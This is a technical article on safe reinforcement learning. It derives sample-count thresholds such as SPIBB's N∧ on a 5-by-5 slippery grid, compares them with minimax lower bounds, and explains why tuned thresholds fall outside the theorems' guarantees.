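# Tuned hyperparameters and theoretical sample-complexity bounds in safe reinforcement learning

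## What a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Engineers use it, or would like to, where a bad decision does damage, such as in robotics, driving and drug dosing. Safe reinforcement learning studies methods that keep the damage within bounds, and many of its algorithms come with a proof. The usual theorem says that if a number in the algorithm (a threshold, the width of a confidence interval, a step size) takes the value that a formula prescribes, then with high probability the resulting behaviour is safe. The prescribed value is often so cautious that the algorithm can change almost nothing on a realistic amount of data, so practitioners replace it with a less cautious one found by trial, which the theorem does not cover.

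### A robot on a grid

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states and actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t (counting from 0) multiplied by γ^t so that later rewards count for less. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return from the starting state.

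This section uses a small example from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019). A robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a 5 by 5 grid and has to reach the top-right cell. When it tries to move up, down, left or right, it goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. We assume that a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Arrival earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Without slips, the robot could arrive in eight moves, for a return of 0.95^7, or about 0.70. With slips, the best possible policy has an expected return of 0.6, about the same as always arriving on the eleventh move.

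The baseline policy is the decision rule already in use, against which any new policy is judged. On the grid it is a somewhat random rule with an expected return of 0.4, equivalent to reaching the goal on the nineteenth move every time. If the baseline also collected the data, the literature calls it the behaviour policy. The data are a list of transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The algorithms below count the transitions for each state-action pair, of which the grid has 25 × 4 = 100. The baseline takes some actions very rarely, so even large data sets contain some pairs only once or twice. Laroche and colleagues attribute the worst policies in their experiments to those pairs. A learner that treats a single lucky slip as typical will plan a route through a shortcut that does not exist.

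### Three meanings of "safe"

In the literature on learning from recorded data, "safe" usually means not worse than the baseline. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the current form of the definition, which requires that, with probability above 1−δ, the new policy's expected return is at least the baseline's minus ζ. The admissible loss is ζ, and the failure probability is δ. With ζ = 0.05, a new policy for the grid robot needs an expected return of at least 0.35.

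By a safety guarantee, a roboticist is more likely to mean that the robot never enters certain states. Suppose the bottom-right cell of the grid is a pit. A hard safety constraint then requires the robot to stay out of it, both during and after learning, except with a small set probability. The exception is necessary because no policy on this grid can reduce the risk to zero. Whatever move the robot requests, it has at least a 5% chance of moving right, so it has at least a 0.05^4 chance (about six in a million) of sliding along the bottom row into the pit in its first four moves.

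Most work on deep reinforcement learning uses a third meaning, that expected cost stays under a limit. It models the problem as a constrained MDP, which adds a cost signal, separate from the reward, and a number that *SGPC* (2026) calls "the safety threshold or the cost limit". The policy has to maximise expected return while keeping its expected total cost below that limit. If each move that ends in the pit costs 1, a limit of 0.5 allows an average of one such move every two runs.

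Cost is kept separate from reward because subtracting a penalty from the reward may not prevent unsafe behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent with a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the penalty is on the wrong scale. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues trained insulin-dosing policies on a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes. Their comparison algorithm, whose reward penalised low blood sugar, often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. An algorithm with an explicit constraint never did so in 200 trials.

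The three meanings come apart easily. Here are three policies for the grid with a pit, checked against each of them:

| Policy | Return at least the baseline's 0.4? | Keeps out of the pit? | Expected cost below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right along the bottom edge, then up | Yes | No, it enters in well over half its runs | No |
| Always request "left" | No, the return is close to 0 | Yes, apart from a tiny probability | Yes |
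| Along the top edge in 99 runs of 100; in the other run, 40 moves in the pit | Yes | No, it enters in 1% of runs | Yes, about 0.4 |

The policy in the last row meets its cost limit, but if 40 moves in the pit destroy the robot, it destroys one robot in every hundred runs. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same objection to expected-cost limits in general, because they let a policy balance rare catastrophes against many harmless runs. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also ranks an expected-cost constraint as weaker than a requirement that holds at every time step.

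Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits. A cost limit of 0.01 on pit moves therefore caps the chance of entering the pit at 1%, and a limit of 0.5 caps it at 50%. A limit of 1 or more gives no cap.

Such conflicts also occur in real data. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis to score treatment policies on survival and, separately, on how often they used treatments that were rare in the records. The clinicians scored about 65 on survival and 13.6 on rare treatments, where lower is better. A policy optimised for survival alone did much better on survival, at about 98, but about twice as badly on rare treatments, at 27.6. Its survival score is also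 only an estimate from the records, which contain the least evidence about the rare treatments it uses more often. A conventional single-objective learner trained on the same data recommended vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in 562 of the 722 patient states in which clinicians usually gave none.

Guarantees also differ in when they apply. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues record separately whether each method is proven safe during training and whether it is proven safe only after convergence. Several of the best-known deep methods have neither proof. An algorithm that is safe only at convergence may drive a real robot into the pit many times during training. Learning from recorded data avoids this problem because the learner takes no actions while it trains.

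### What "with probability at least 1−δ" refers to

Thomas and colleagues write the guarantee as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−δ. The algorithm a takes a data set D, which is the only random quantity in the expression, and returns a policy a(D). The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when the policy is unacceptable. For the grid robot with ζ = 0.05, g is 0.35 minus the policy's expected return.

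If a thousand teams each let the baseline robot run for a week, collect their own data, and run the same algorithm on it with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of them will end up with a policy whose expected return is below 0.35. This does not mean that 95% of the robot's runs will go well. Each team's policy has one fixed expected return, so an unlucky team's policy is bad every day the team uses it. A tutorial from UMass stresses that the inequality is a property of the algorithm, not of any one solution it returns.

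Laroche and colleagues observe that most real-world agents are deployed on many devices at once and are hard to patch quickly. If the data were unlucky, all the devices share the fault. For a fleet of ten thousand robots, a δ of 0.05 means at most a one-in-twenty chance that all ten thousand are inferior, not that five hundred of them will be.

When the agent learns by acting, the probability covers the whole course of learning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, with probability at least 1−2δ, every policy their algorithm uses during learning has an expected cost under the limit. This probability is over the system's noise and the random models the algorithm draws to represent its uncertainty. Even when this guarantee holds, a single episode's cost can exceed the limit, because the limit applies to the average. Vignola and colleagues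 leave constraints on every state to future work.

Some papers define the probability differently. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian criterion, in which the data are fixed and the probability is over the MDPs that remain plausible given those data. However, their proof uses concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average of random draws is likely to be from its true value, and the probability in those inequalities is over the data. In what follows, δ is a probability over the random data.

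### From a confidence level to a sample size

The simplest concentration inequality is Hoeffding's, and almost every sample count in this field descends from it or from a close relative. Take one unknown probability on the grid, say the chance p that a request to go up from a particular cell does move the robot up. (It is 0.75, but the learner does not know that.) Each visit is a toss of a biased coin. After n independent tosses the observed frequency is p̂, and Hoeffding's inequality reads

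Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The proof starts with Markov's inequality, which shows that, for any λ > 0, the chance that the total number of successes exceeds np by nε or more is at most exp(−λnε) times the average of exp(λ × excess over np). Hoeffding showed that this average is at most exp(nλ²/8) for quantities between 0 and 1. The product of the two bounds is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The factor of 2 covers errors in the other direction.

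To get a sample size, set the right-hand side to δ or less and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The bound gives 185 visits for an error ε of at most 0.1 with failure probability δ = 0.05. Halving the error to 0.05 raises this to 738, because the number of visits scales with 1/ε². Keeping the error at 0.1 and cutting the failure probability from 5% to 1% raises it only to 265, because δ is inside a logarithm.

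A policy depends on many such probabilities, and the proof needs all the estimates to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of m bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances, whether or not they are independent. Allowing each event a probability of at most δ/m therefore keeps the total at or below δ, and the sample size becomes ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²). For one probability in each of the grid's 100 state-action pairs, the requirement rises from 185 to 415 visits per pair. Satija and colleagues use the same bound to protect several objectives at once, and their error term grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives.

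So a hundredfold increase in the number of unknowns little more than doubles the data needed per pair. But collecting that data can take many runs if a pair is rare. If the baseline passes through a cell once per run and takes some action there 1% of the time, it needs about 41,500 runs to try that action 415 times. The count threshold sets how often a pair must appear before the algorithm may depart from the baseline there. Its formula applies the same two steps to the whole distribution over next states, then allows for errors that build up over time.

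Both steps are pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, so it gives the same bound for a 5% chance of slipping as for a fair coin. The union bound adds the failure probabilities as if no two failures could happen together. Even for a fair coin, where the variance is greatest, the usual textbook calculation gives 97 visits where Hoeffding gives 185. But that calculation treats the observed frequency as normally distributed, which is not exactly true for any finite number of visits. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions "quasi-Seldonian", and reserve "Seldonian" for those whose guarantee needs no such assumption.

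### Three kinds of number

The literature has no settled term for the many adjustable numbers in a safe algorithm. Laroche and colleagues call ζ and δ "meta-parameters" and the count threshold a "hyper-parameter", while *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) uses "hyper-parameter" for all of them. Using one term for all of them obscures a difference that matters to anyone setting the values. This reference uses its own classification of stated, derived and assumed numbers.

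The user chooses the admissible loss ζ, the failure probability δ and the cost limit. No theorem can supply these numbers, because they depend on how serious a failure is and who bears the consequences. Changing one of them openly changes the guarantee. A hospital that raises δ from 0.01 to 0.1, for example, accepts ten times the risk of a policy worse than the guarantee allows, and it can state this in writing.

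Researchers sometimes tune even δ, the probability with which a guarantee is allowed to fail. Laroche and colleagues compared their algorithm with high-confidence policy improvement, an older method that estimates a new policy's return by reweighting recorded runs. They searched over the older method's δ and reported the value that performed best, which was 0.9. A guarantee at that setting may fail up to 90% of the time, yet on the grid the method was "near safe" even in its worst 1% of runs. This suggests that such bounds can be very loose, but a user who copied the setting would have almost no guarantee.

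Derived numbers follow from a proof once the other two kinds are given. They include the count threshold, the step size, and the confidence multiplier, which multiplies a model's standard deviation to give its confidence interval. Without a view about ζ, δ or the world, a user has no basis for choosing them. Moving one in the cautious direction (more data per pair, wider intervals, smaller steps) keeps the theorem true but reduces performance. If it moves the other way, the theorem no longer supports the guarantee at the stated numbers. Vignola and colleagues, for instance, derive how many random models their algorithm must draw for its guarantee, then report that far fewer were enough in practice. That result applies to the systems they tried, and the theorem does not cover the smaller number.

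A user who sets a less cautious value than the derived one can still have a guarantee. Engelen and colleagues note that practitioners often fix the count threshold and δ first and then compute the possible loss ζ. The theorem still holds for the resulting ζ, but that ζ may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. On the grid, no return can fall below 0 and the baseline earns 0.4, so a guarantee with ζ = 0.4 or more holds for every policy, including the one that always requests "left". Such a bound is vacuous, and the calculation of ζ includes no check for this.

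Assumed numbers describe the environment. They include the largest possible return, the Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast a function can change, and the RKHS norm, which measures how complex a function is relative to a kernel (a chosen rule for how similar two inputs are). For some of these, a valid value is easy to find but may be larger than necessary. For example, the general formula for the largest return, the largest reward divided by 1−γ, gives 20 on the grid, but the true maximum is 1 because the reward arrives only once. Setting a number too high means the algorithm needs more data. Setting it too low is worse because the theorem no longer applies, even though the formulas still produce thresholds and intervals.

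The RKHS norm is harder, because nobody observes it directly. Vignola and colleagues assume a known upper bound on it, and also that at least one policy is safe under every system the bound allows. They make these assumptions because no policy can be certified as safe without some prior knowledge of the dynamics. In practice, they suggest starting from a simulator or earlier data. The bound then represents the gap between that model and the real machine, so the user has to specify how wrong the simulator could be.

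## Computing the number of samples the theory requires

The best-studied count threshold, N∧, is part of Laroche and colleagues' SPIBB algorithm (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping). SPIBB first estimates a model of the environment, using the frequency of each next state in the recorded data as its probability. It then searches for the policy with the highest return in that model, with the constraint that the new policy must take an action exactly as often as the baseline does wherever that state-action pair appears fewer than N∧ times in the data.

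Suppose the baseline chooses among four actions in a cell with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain fewer than N∧ examples of the first and last actions. SPIBB keeps those two probabilities and moves the remaining 0.7 to whichever of the other two actions has the higher estimated value in the model. SPIBB always follows the baseline when N∧ is very large, and chooses the action with the highest estimated value in every cell when N∧ = 0.

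### From a loss to a count

The derivation starts with one state-action pair and the error in its estimated next-state probabilities. This error is usually measured by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. When the grid robot takes the action "up", it moves up, left, right and down with probabilities of 75%, 10%, 10% and 5%. If the estimates from the data are 71%, 12%, 11% and 6%, the L1 distance is 0.08. The maximum distance is 2, which occurs when two distributions have no possible next states in common.

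The L1 distance is also twice the largest gap in probability that the two distributions give to any set of next states. In the example that set is "left, right or down", with 29% against 25%. For any one set, each visit either lands in it or does not, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as it does to a coin. After N visits, the chance that the observed frequency of the set is too high by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−Nε²/2). An environment with |S| states has 2^|S| sets of states, so a union bound over them gives

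Pr(L1 distance ≥ ε) ≤ 2^|S| · exp(−Nε²/2).

This result is known as Weissman's bound. A second union bound covers all |S||A| pairs, where |A| is the number of actions. Half of δ goes to the transition probabilities and half to the estimated rewards, which leaves δ/(2|S||A|) for each pair's transitions. Solving for ε gives the largest error that the data still allow:

ε = √( (2/N) · ln(2|S||A|·2^|S|/δ) ).

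That error carries over to the model's estimate of a policy's return. Let Vmax be the largest absolute value that a return can take. At each step, the model may be wrong about the reward by at most εVmax, and about the value of the place where the robot lands by at most another εVmax. An error made t steps into a run is multiplied by γ^t, and 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1−γ), often called the horizon, which is 20 on the grid. The model's estimate of any permitted policy's return is therefore off by at most 2εVmax/(1−γ).

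The comparison involves two policies, so this error counts twice. In the model, SPIBB's policy is at least as good as the baseline, because the baseline is itself one of the permitted policies. In reality the new policy may be worse than its estimate by 2εVmax/(1−γ) and the baseline better than its estimate by the same amount. The loss is then at most 4εVmax/(1−γ). Setting this equal to ζ and solving for the number of visits gives the threshold:

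N∧ = 32·Vmax² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · ln(2|S||A|·2^|S|/δ).

Pairs below the threshold need separate treatment because their estimated probabilities may be badly wrong. Laroche and colleagues regroup the robot's moves so that these pairs never appear alone. Each compound move is a well-sampled action followed by baseline actions until the robot reaches another well-sampled choice. The theorem requires the baseline to have collected the data because the data then contain whole stretches of baseline behaviour, which show directly where compound moves end.

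### Thirty-two million visits

For the grid, |S| = 25, |A| = 4, γ = 0.95 and Vmax = 1. With ζ = δ = 0.1, the factor in front of the logarithm is 1,280,000 and the logarithm is 24.9, so N∧ is about 32 million visits to each state-action pair. Even if the data covered all 100 pairs equally, they would have to contain 3.2 billion moves. If the baseline tries a pair once in a hundred runs, collecting enough visits to it would take 3.2 billion runs, or about 6,000 years at one run a minute.

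The count is so high because the proof requires ε to be 0.00125. The data must therefore narrow the estimate of the 75% chance of moving in the intended direction to between 74.94% and 75.06% for every pair at once.

The same formula also works in reverse, from a threshold to a loss:

ζ = (4Vmax/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2|S||A|·2^|S|/δ) ).

With a threshold of 20, one of the values Laroche and colleagues used in their experiments, the theory guarantees only that the loss is at most 126. The baseline's value on the grid is 0.4, so this guarantee rules out no policy. At 20 visits, the bound on the L1 error is 1.58, and the L1 distance between two distributions is never more than 2. Below 13 visits, the bound on the L1 error exceeds 2, so it gives no information about even a single pair. The bound on the loss drops below 0.4, and so begins to rule out the worst policies, only at about 2 million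 visits per pair.

The full loss formula in SPIBB's theorem has one more term, which subtracts the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. This gain is unknown until the algorithm has run, so a threshold chosen in advance has to leave it out. Once known, it can help a great deal when the threshold is large. Suppose the gain in the model is 0.2, the real difference between the optimal policy and the baseline. With a threshold of 8 million visits, the error term is also 0.2, so the theorem guarantees no loss. With a threshold of 20, the gain makes little difference, since it lowers the loss bound of 126 by at most 1.

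### Which factors are slack

The loss ζ and the horizon affect the count most because both are squared in the formula. Halving ζ raises the count from 32 million to 128 million, while cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it only to 35 million. Accepting more risk therefore reduces the count only slightly. Relaxing ζ reduces it much more, but ζ cannot exceed 0.4 on this grid.

Vmax is also squared, so a user who enters the general formula's value of 20 for the grid, instead of the true maximum of 1, will get 12.8 billion visits per pair. Finding the true maximum takes only some thought about the reward, and here it reduces the number of visits by a factor of 400.

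The logarithm is 24.9, of which 17.3 comes from 2^25, the number of sets of states. A single move on the grid has at most four possible outcomes, and replacing 2^25 with 2^4 lowers the required number of samples to 13.3 million. But a compound move can end in any cell, so the substitution is valid only if every pair is above the threshold, which rules out compound moves, and the user knows in advance which next states are possible.

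A smaller constant also applies in that case. Laroche and colleagues start from an older theorem, which has 8 where SPIBB has 32. It gives 8 million visits for the grid, or 3.3 million with four outcomes per move. But it requires enough visits to every state-action pair, so a single rarely visited pair voids the guarantee for the whole policy. In all of their experiments, the older theorem would have had to use the maximum error of 2.

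The difference between 8 and 32 comes from counting the errors in reward and in next state separately, each at up to εVmax. Laroche and colleagues suspect that one εVmax per step is enough for SPIBB as well, which would cut the required number of samples by a factor of four, but they do not prove it.

### Two outcomes at a time

In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) try to remove the 2^|S| by replacing each draw among many next states with a series of draws that have two outcomes each. When the robot tries to go up, the first draw decides whether it goes up (75%). If it doesn't, the second decides whether it goes left (0.10/0.25, or 40%). If it does neither, the last decides between right (two thirds) and down (one third). Multiplying the probabilities that lead to "down" gives 0.25 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.05, the same as in the original single draw.

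Each intermediate draw becomes an extra state of the environment, with one available action, no reward and no discounting. Every policy therefore has the same return in the expanded environment as in the original. The expansion exists only in the proof, and SPIBB itself runs unchanged. With two outcomes per draw, 2^|S| shrinks to 4, while the number of states grows to at most |S|²|A|. The new threshold is

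N∧ = 32·Vmax² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ),

or about 17 million for the grid. It is smaller than the original whenever 2^|S| exceeds 4|S||A|, which leaves out only environments with very few states and many actions.

The second improvement in *More for Less* is to compute the interval for each two-outcome draw from the beta distribution instead of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives only an upper limit on the chance of a large error. The beta distribution describes what the data imply about an unknown probability if every value was equally likely beforehand. For a given number of visits, the interval is widest when the two outcomes are equally frequent, so its worst-case width depends only on N∧ and δ. N∧ has no closed formula, but binary search gives a value of about 12.5 million for the grid.

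The printed theorem for this method omits a factor of 2 that the table in the same paper includes. A user who programs the theorem as printed will get a loss of at least 40 on the grid, however large the data set. The beta interval treats the data as fixed and the transition probability as random, whereas δ elsewhere in this reference refers to random data. The two kinds of interval nearly coincide with millions of visits, but they may differ more with a few dozen visits or with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

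The following counts are for four actions, Vmax = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1.

| States | SPIBB formula | Two-successor formula | Inverse-beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.9 million | 17.4 million | 12.5 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 20.9 million | 15.9 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 26.8 million | 21.6 million |

SPIBB's count grows linearly with the number of states, while the other two grow logarithmically. At 100 states, the two closed formulas differ by a factor of 4.8. *More for Less* gives a factor of 10 for "around a hundred states", but the formulas differ that much only at about 250 states. The conclusion in *More for Less* that more than 10 million visits per pair are "infeasible in practice" holds for every entry in the table.

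The published proof of the two-successor formula also has a gap. Wienhöft and colleagues classify the extra states as permanently under-sampled, and SPIBB's argument then absorbs them into compound moves. The proof applies the two-outcome bound to each compound move, even though the move still has as many possible endings as before. In the example, the bound covers the error in "up or not up" but omits the errors in the later draws, which have fewer data. Adding those errors, weighted by how often each draw occurs, makes the total error on the grid about 1.9 times larger. This raises the count to 62 million, which is worse than SPIBB's original 32 million.

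The conclusion may still be correct, because other results, discussed below, show that the data needed per pair need not grow with the number of states. But the inverse-beta count uses the same construction, so the gap affects it too. Someone who has to defend a certificate today should use the figure of 32 million.

### Pooling samples and removing actions

Another way to lower the count is to give the algorithm a parametric model of the environment, as Engelen and colleagues do. The user writes each transition probability as an expression in a few unknowns. In the paper's version of the grid, the robot moves as intended with probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1−p)/3, and p is the same everywhere. Pairs with the same expressions have the same probabilities, so their visits can be pooled. Here all 100 pairs form one pool, so SPIBB's formula requires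 32 million recorded moves in total instead of 32 million for each pair.

Since the threshold applies to the pool, the algorithm may choose an action that the baseline never tried in that cell. The guarantee still holds if the user's expressions are right. If the robot slips more in a wet corner of the floor and the expressions ignore this, the estimate for that corner is wrong however much data the pool contains, and neither N∧ nor δ accounts for the error. The shared structure is an assumed quantity in the sense of the previous section, and getting it wrong carries the same danger as setting a Lipschitz constant too low.

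Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that cannot be optimal, without using any data. For each state, they compute the return the agent could guarantee if an adversary chose every next state from the possible ones, and the return it could reach if a helper chose. When an action's value with the helper is below the state's value against the adversary, no optimal policy takes that action. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. On the slippery grid it removes nothing, because an adversary can always keep the robot from its goal. A more exact version, which solves the equations with a general-purpose logic solver, took six hours to establish that one state-action pair of the grid could not be removed. A second solver stopped without an answer after twelve hours.

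Both practical methods reduced the data needed in experiments that used a tuned threshold of 200 and ran 1,024 random seeds per environment. SPIBB needed more than a hundred times as much data as pooling on the grid and on a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced the data needed by a factor of about a hundred in Taxi and Pac-Man, the only two environments where it had any effect. Taxi was the only environment where both methods applied, and using them together gave the largest reduction.

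However, in Taxi, rock-paper-scissors and a resource-gathering task, some seeds ended below the baseline, and they fell further below it with pooling than with plain SPIBB. With pooling, one wrong estimate affects every pair in the pool. The researchers tried raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors, and this suppressed the effect.

Engelen and colleagues note that all the drops stayed within the certified loss ζ. For rock-paper-scissors, that loss is about 41 at a threshold of 200 and 19 at 1,000. But the opponent plays one option 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, so no policy can expect to win or lose by more than 0.1 points a round, or 2 points over the game. The best and worst policies therefore differ by at most 4 points, and any policy would have stayed within the certified loss. For Taxi, the certified loss is about 2,895. The experiments are good evidence that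 pooling saves data, but they do not test the guarantee.

The formula for N∧ in their paper also has a misprint, with ζ in the denominator where ζ² belongs. For the grid, the misprinted formula gives 1.7 million visits instead of 17 million, and a user who relied on it for a loss of 0.1 would have a certificate only for 0.32.

### How much data any algorithm needs

The thresholds above are upper bounds on the data required, so a better proof might show that less is enough. Researchers prove a minimax lower bound by constructing environments so hard to tell apart that no algorithm can succeed in all of them with less than a given amount of data.

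Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave the first such bound to match an algorithm's performance. They assume that the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair on request. Learning the best achievable values to within ε then takes a total number of samples proportional to

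|S||A| · ln(|S||A|/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²).

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for finding a policy within ε of the best. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) settles the logarithmic factor, so the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy is now known up to a constant.

To compare this with N∧, both must use the same scale for returns. Papers on lower bounds usually allow rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, so returns can reach 1/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95. SPIBB's count for the grid uses returns of at most 1, so a loss of 0.1 on SPIBB's scale corresponds to an ε of 2 in those papers. On SPIBB's scale, the lower bound is proportional to ln(|S||A|/δ)/((1−γ)ζ²) visits per pair. This expression is about 14,000 for the grid's size and discount, and the actual bound is that number times a constant that the theory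 does not specify.

SPIBB's 32 million is about 2,300 times larger. The constant in its formula accounts for a factor of 32, the logarithm for 3.6, and an extra power of the horizon for the remaining 20. A fair comparison would also need the constant from the other bound.

The last two factors come from the proof, not from how SPIBB estimates its model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) shows that a learner can reach the optimal rate by estimating transition frequencies and solving the resulting model with any accurate planner, which is what SPIBB does when no pair is below the threshold.

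The bound is loose because the proof multiplies the L1 distance by Vmax. That product is the error in the worst case, where every next state whose probability the data overstate has the highest possible value and every other next state has the lowest. Real values do not follow this pattern. On the grid, the optimal value rises from 0.6 at the start to 1 at the goal, eight cells away, or about 7% per cell. Mistaking one neighbouring cell for another therefore changes the estimated value by far less than Vmax.

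If the value function is fixed in advance, the error is that of an ordinary average of N numbers and does not depend on the number of states. But the values come from the same data as the probabilities, so the two errors are correlated. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, call separating them one of the biggest challenges in analysing such algorithms. They trace the excess in earlier results for learning by interaction to the same multiplication, which there also adds one factor of the number of states and one of the horizon.

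Bounds with better rates still require too many samples to be practical. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives the constants in its proof, and the main one is 72. For an environment with the grid's size and discount, and returns of at most 1, the paper's lemma requires about 1.2 million visits per state-action pair just to estimate one fixed policy's return to within 0.1. An algorithm that chooses its policy from the data needs more.

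Lower bounds also describe the hardest environments of a given size, and a particular environment may be much easier. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) replaces one factor of the horizon with the span H, which measures how much the starting state changes the total reward over a very long run under the best policy. If a bad start loses the agent at most the equivalent of 5 steps of full reward, the count falls by a factor of 4 at γ = 0.95 and by a factor of 20 at γ = 0.99, where the horizon is 100. The result covers environments in which the agent can get from any recurring state to any other, so it does not apply to a robot that can fall into a pit and never get out.

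The lower bounds set the minimum number of samples any algorithm needs to be sure of finding a policy within ζ of the best. None of these bounds limits safe improvement itself, which requires only a policy at most ζ worse than the baseline. Any policy within ζ of the best meets that requirement, but so does the baseline, so an algorithm that always returns the baseline needs no data. The lower bounds also assume that the learner can request samples of any state-action pair, whereas a recorded data set contains only what the baseline happened to do.

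### The extra cost of never exceeding a limit

For constrained problems, where expected cost must stay below a limit, the lower bounds do provide some information about safety. Vaswani and colleagues compare two goals. In both, the learner must find a policy whose return is within ε of the best the constraint allows. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to exceed the cost limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no violation.

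Relaxed feasibility needs no more data, up to logarithmic factors, than a problem without constraints. Strict feasibility needs 1/s² times as much, where s is the Slater constant as a fraction of the largest possible total cost. The Slater constant is the difference between the cost limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. Vaswani and colleagues write it as ζ, but it is unrelated to the admissible loss.

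This extra factor arises because an algorithm has to aim for a stricter limit in the estimated model to be sure of respecting the real one. Each unit of tightening can reduce the return by up to about 1/s units, because when the safest policy is barely safe, small changes in the limit rule out a large share of the good policies. To keep the loss in return within ε, the learner can therefore tighten the limit by only about ε·s, and it has to estimate constraint costs to that accuracy. Since the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, this adds the factor 1/s². Vaswani and colleagues also prove the matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case.

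The table puts the results in common units, with returns and costs of at most 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows. The loss ζ is relative to the baseline in the first two rows and to the best permitted policy in the others.

| Guarantee | Visits per pair | 25 states, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe improvement, SPIBB formula | (number of states) / ((1−γ)²ζ²) | 1,000,000 |
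| Safe improvement, two-successor formula | 1 / ((1−γ)²ζ²) | 40,000 |
| Near-optimal policy, no constraint | 1 / ((1−γ)ζ²) | 2,000 |
| Near-optimal, may exceed the cost limit by ζ | 1 / ((1−γ)ζ²) | 2,000 |
| Near-optimal, never exceeds the limit, s = 0.1 | 1 / ((1−γ)ζ²s²) | 200,000 |

The grid with a pit shows how large the last factor can be. As before, each move that ends in the pit costs 1. Costs are discounted at the same rate as rewards, so the largest possible total is 20. If the cost limit is 0.5 and the safest policy costs almost nothing, s is 0.5/20, or 0.025, and strict feasibility multiplies the data by 1,600. A limit of 0.05 multiplies it by 160,000. Zero violation therefore requires the most data in applications with the lowest limits. An engineer who can accept a small overshoot is much better off lowering the stated limit by that amount and using a relaxed method, provided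 that the overshoot is small compared with the limit.

Liu and colleagues show that the same difference between relaxed and strict feasibility remains when the learner has no simulator and gathers its data by acting. With episodes of H steps, the relaxed version needs a number of episodes proportional to H³|S||A|/ε², and the strict version needs H⁵|S||A|/ε² divided by the square of the Slater constant. Acting in the environment therefore needs no more samples, in order of magnitude, than querying a simulator. The strict guarantee covers only the expected cost of the policy the learner returns, and the policies it tries while learning may exceed the limit.

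## Replacing the required sample count with a tuned threshold

At a threshold of 20 visits, SPIBB's theorem does not rule out any policy on the grid. Laroche and colleagues ran the algorithm mostly with thresholds between 5 and 20, but it rarely did worse than the baseline, even in its worst runs. The explanation must lie in how the algorithm uses the threshold and in the test environments.

### One improvement step in one state

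SPIBB starts from the baseline and improves it in rounds. In each round, it computes the value of every action in the estimated model, assuming the robot follows the current policy afterwards, and then changes the action probabilities in each state. The table shows one such change in the four-action state described earlier, with the estimated values from Laroche and colleagues.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
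|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Moving the probability of action 2 to action 3 raises the average estimated value in this state from 2.6 to 3.0. SPIBB keeps action 4 at the baseline's probability of 0.2 because its estimated value of 4 is based on too little data. A learner with no threshold would always choose action 4.

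The algorithm then recomputes all the values for the new policy and repeats the step until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that the final policy is the best, in the estimated model, among those that copy the baseline on rare pairs. SPIBB can only redistribute probability among well-sampled actions, so it can't change the policy in a state with fewer than two of them. If only action 3 had enough data, its probability would stay at 0.3.

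### From a requirement to a setting

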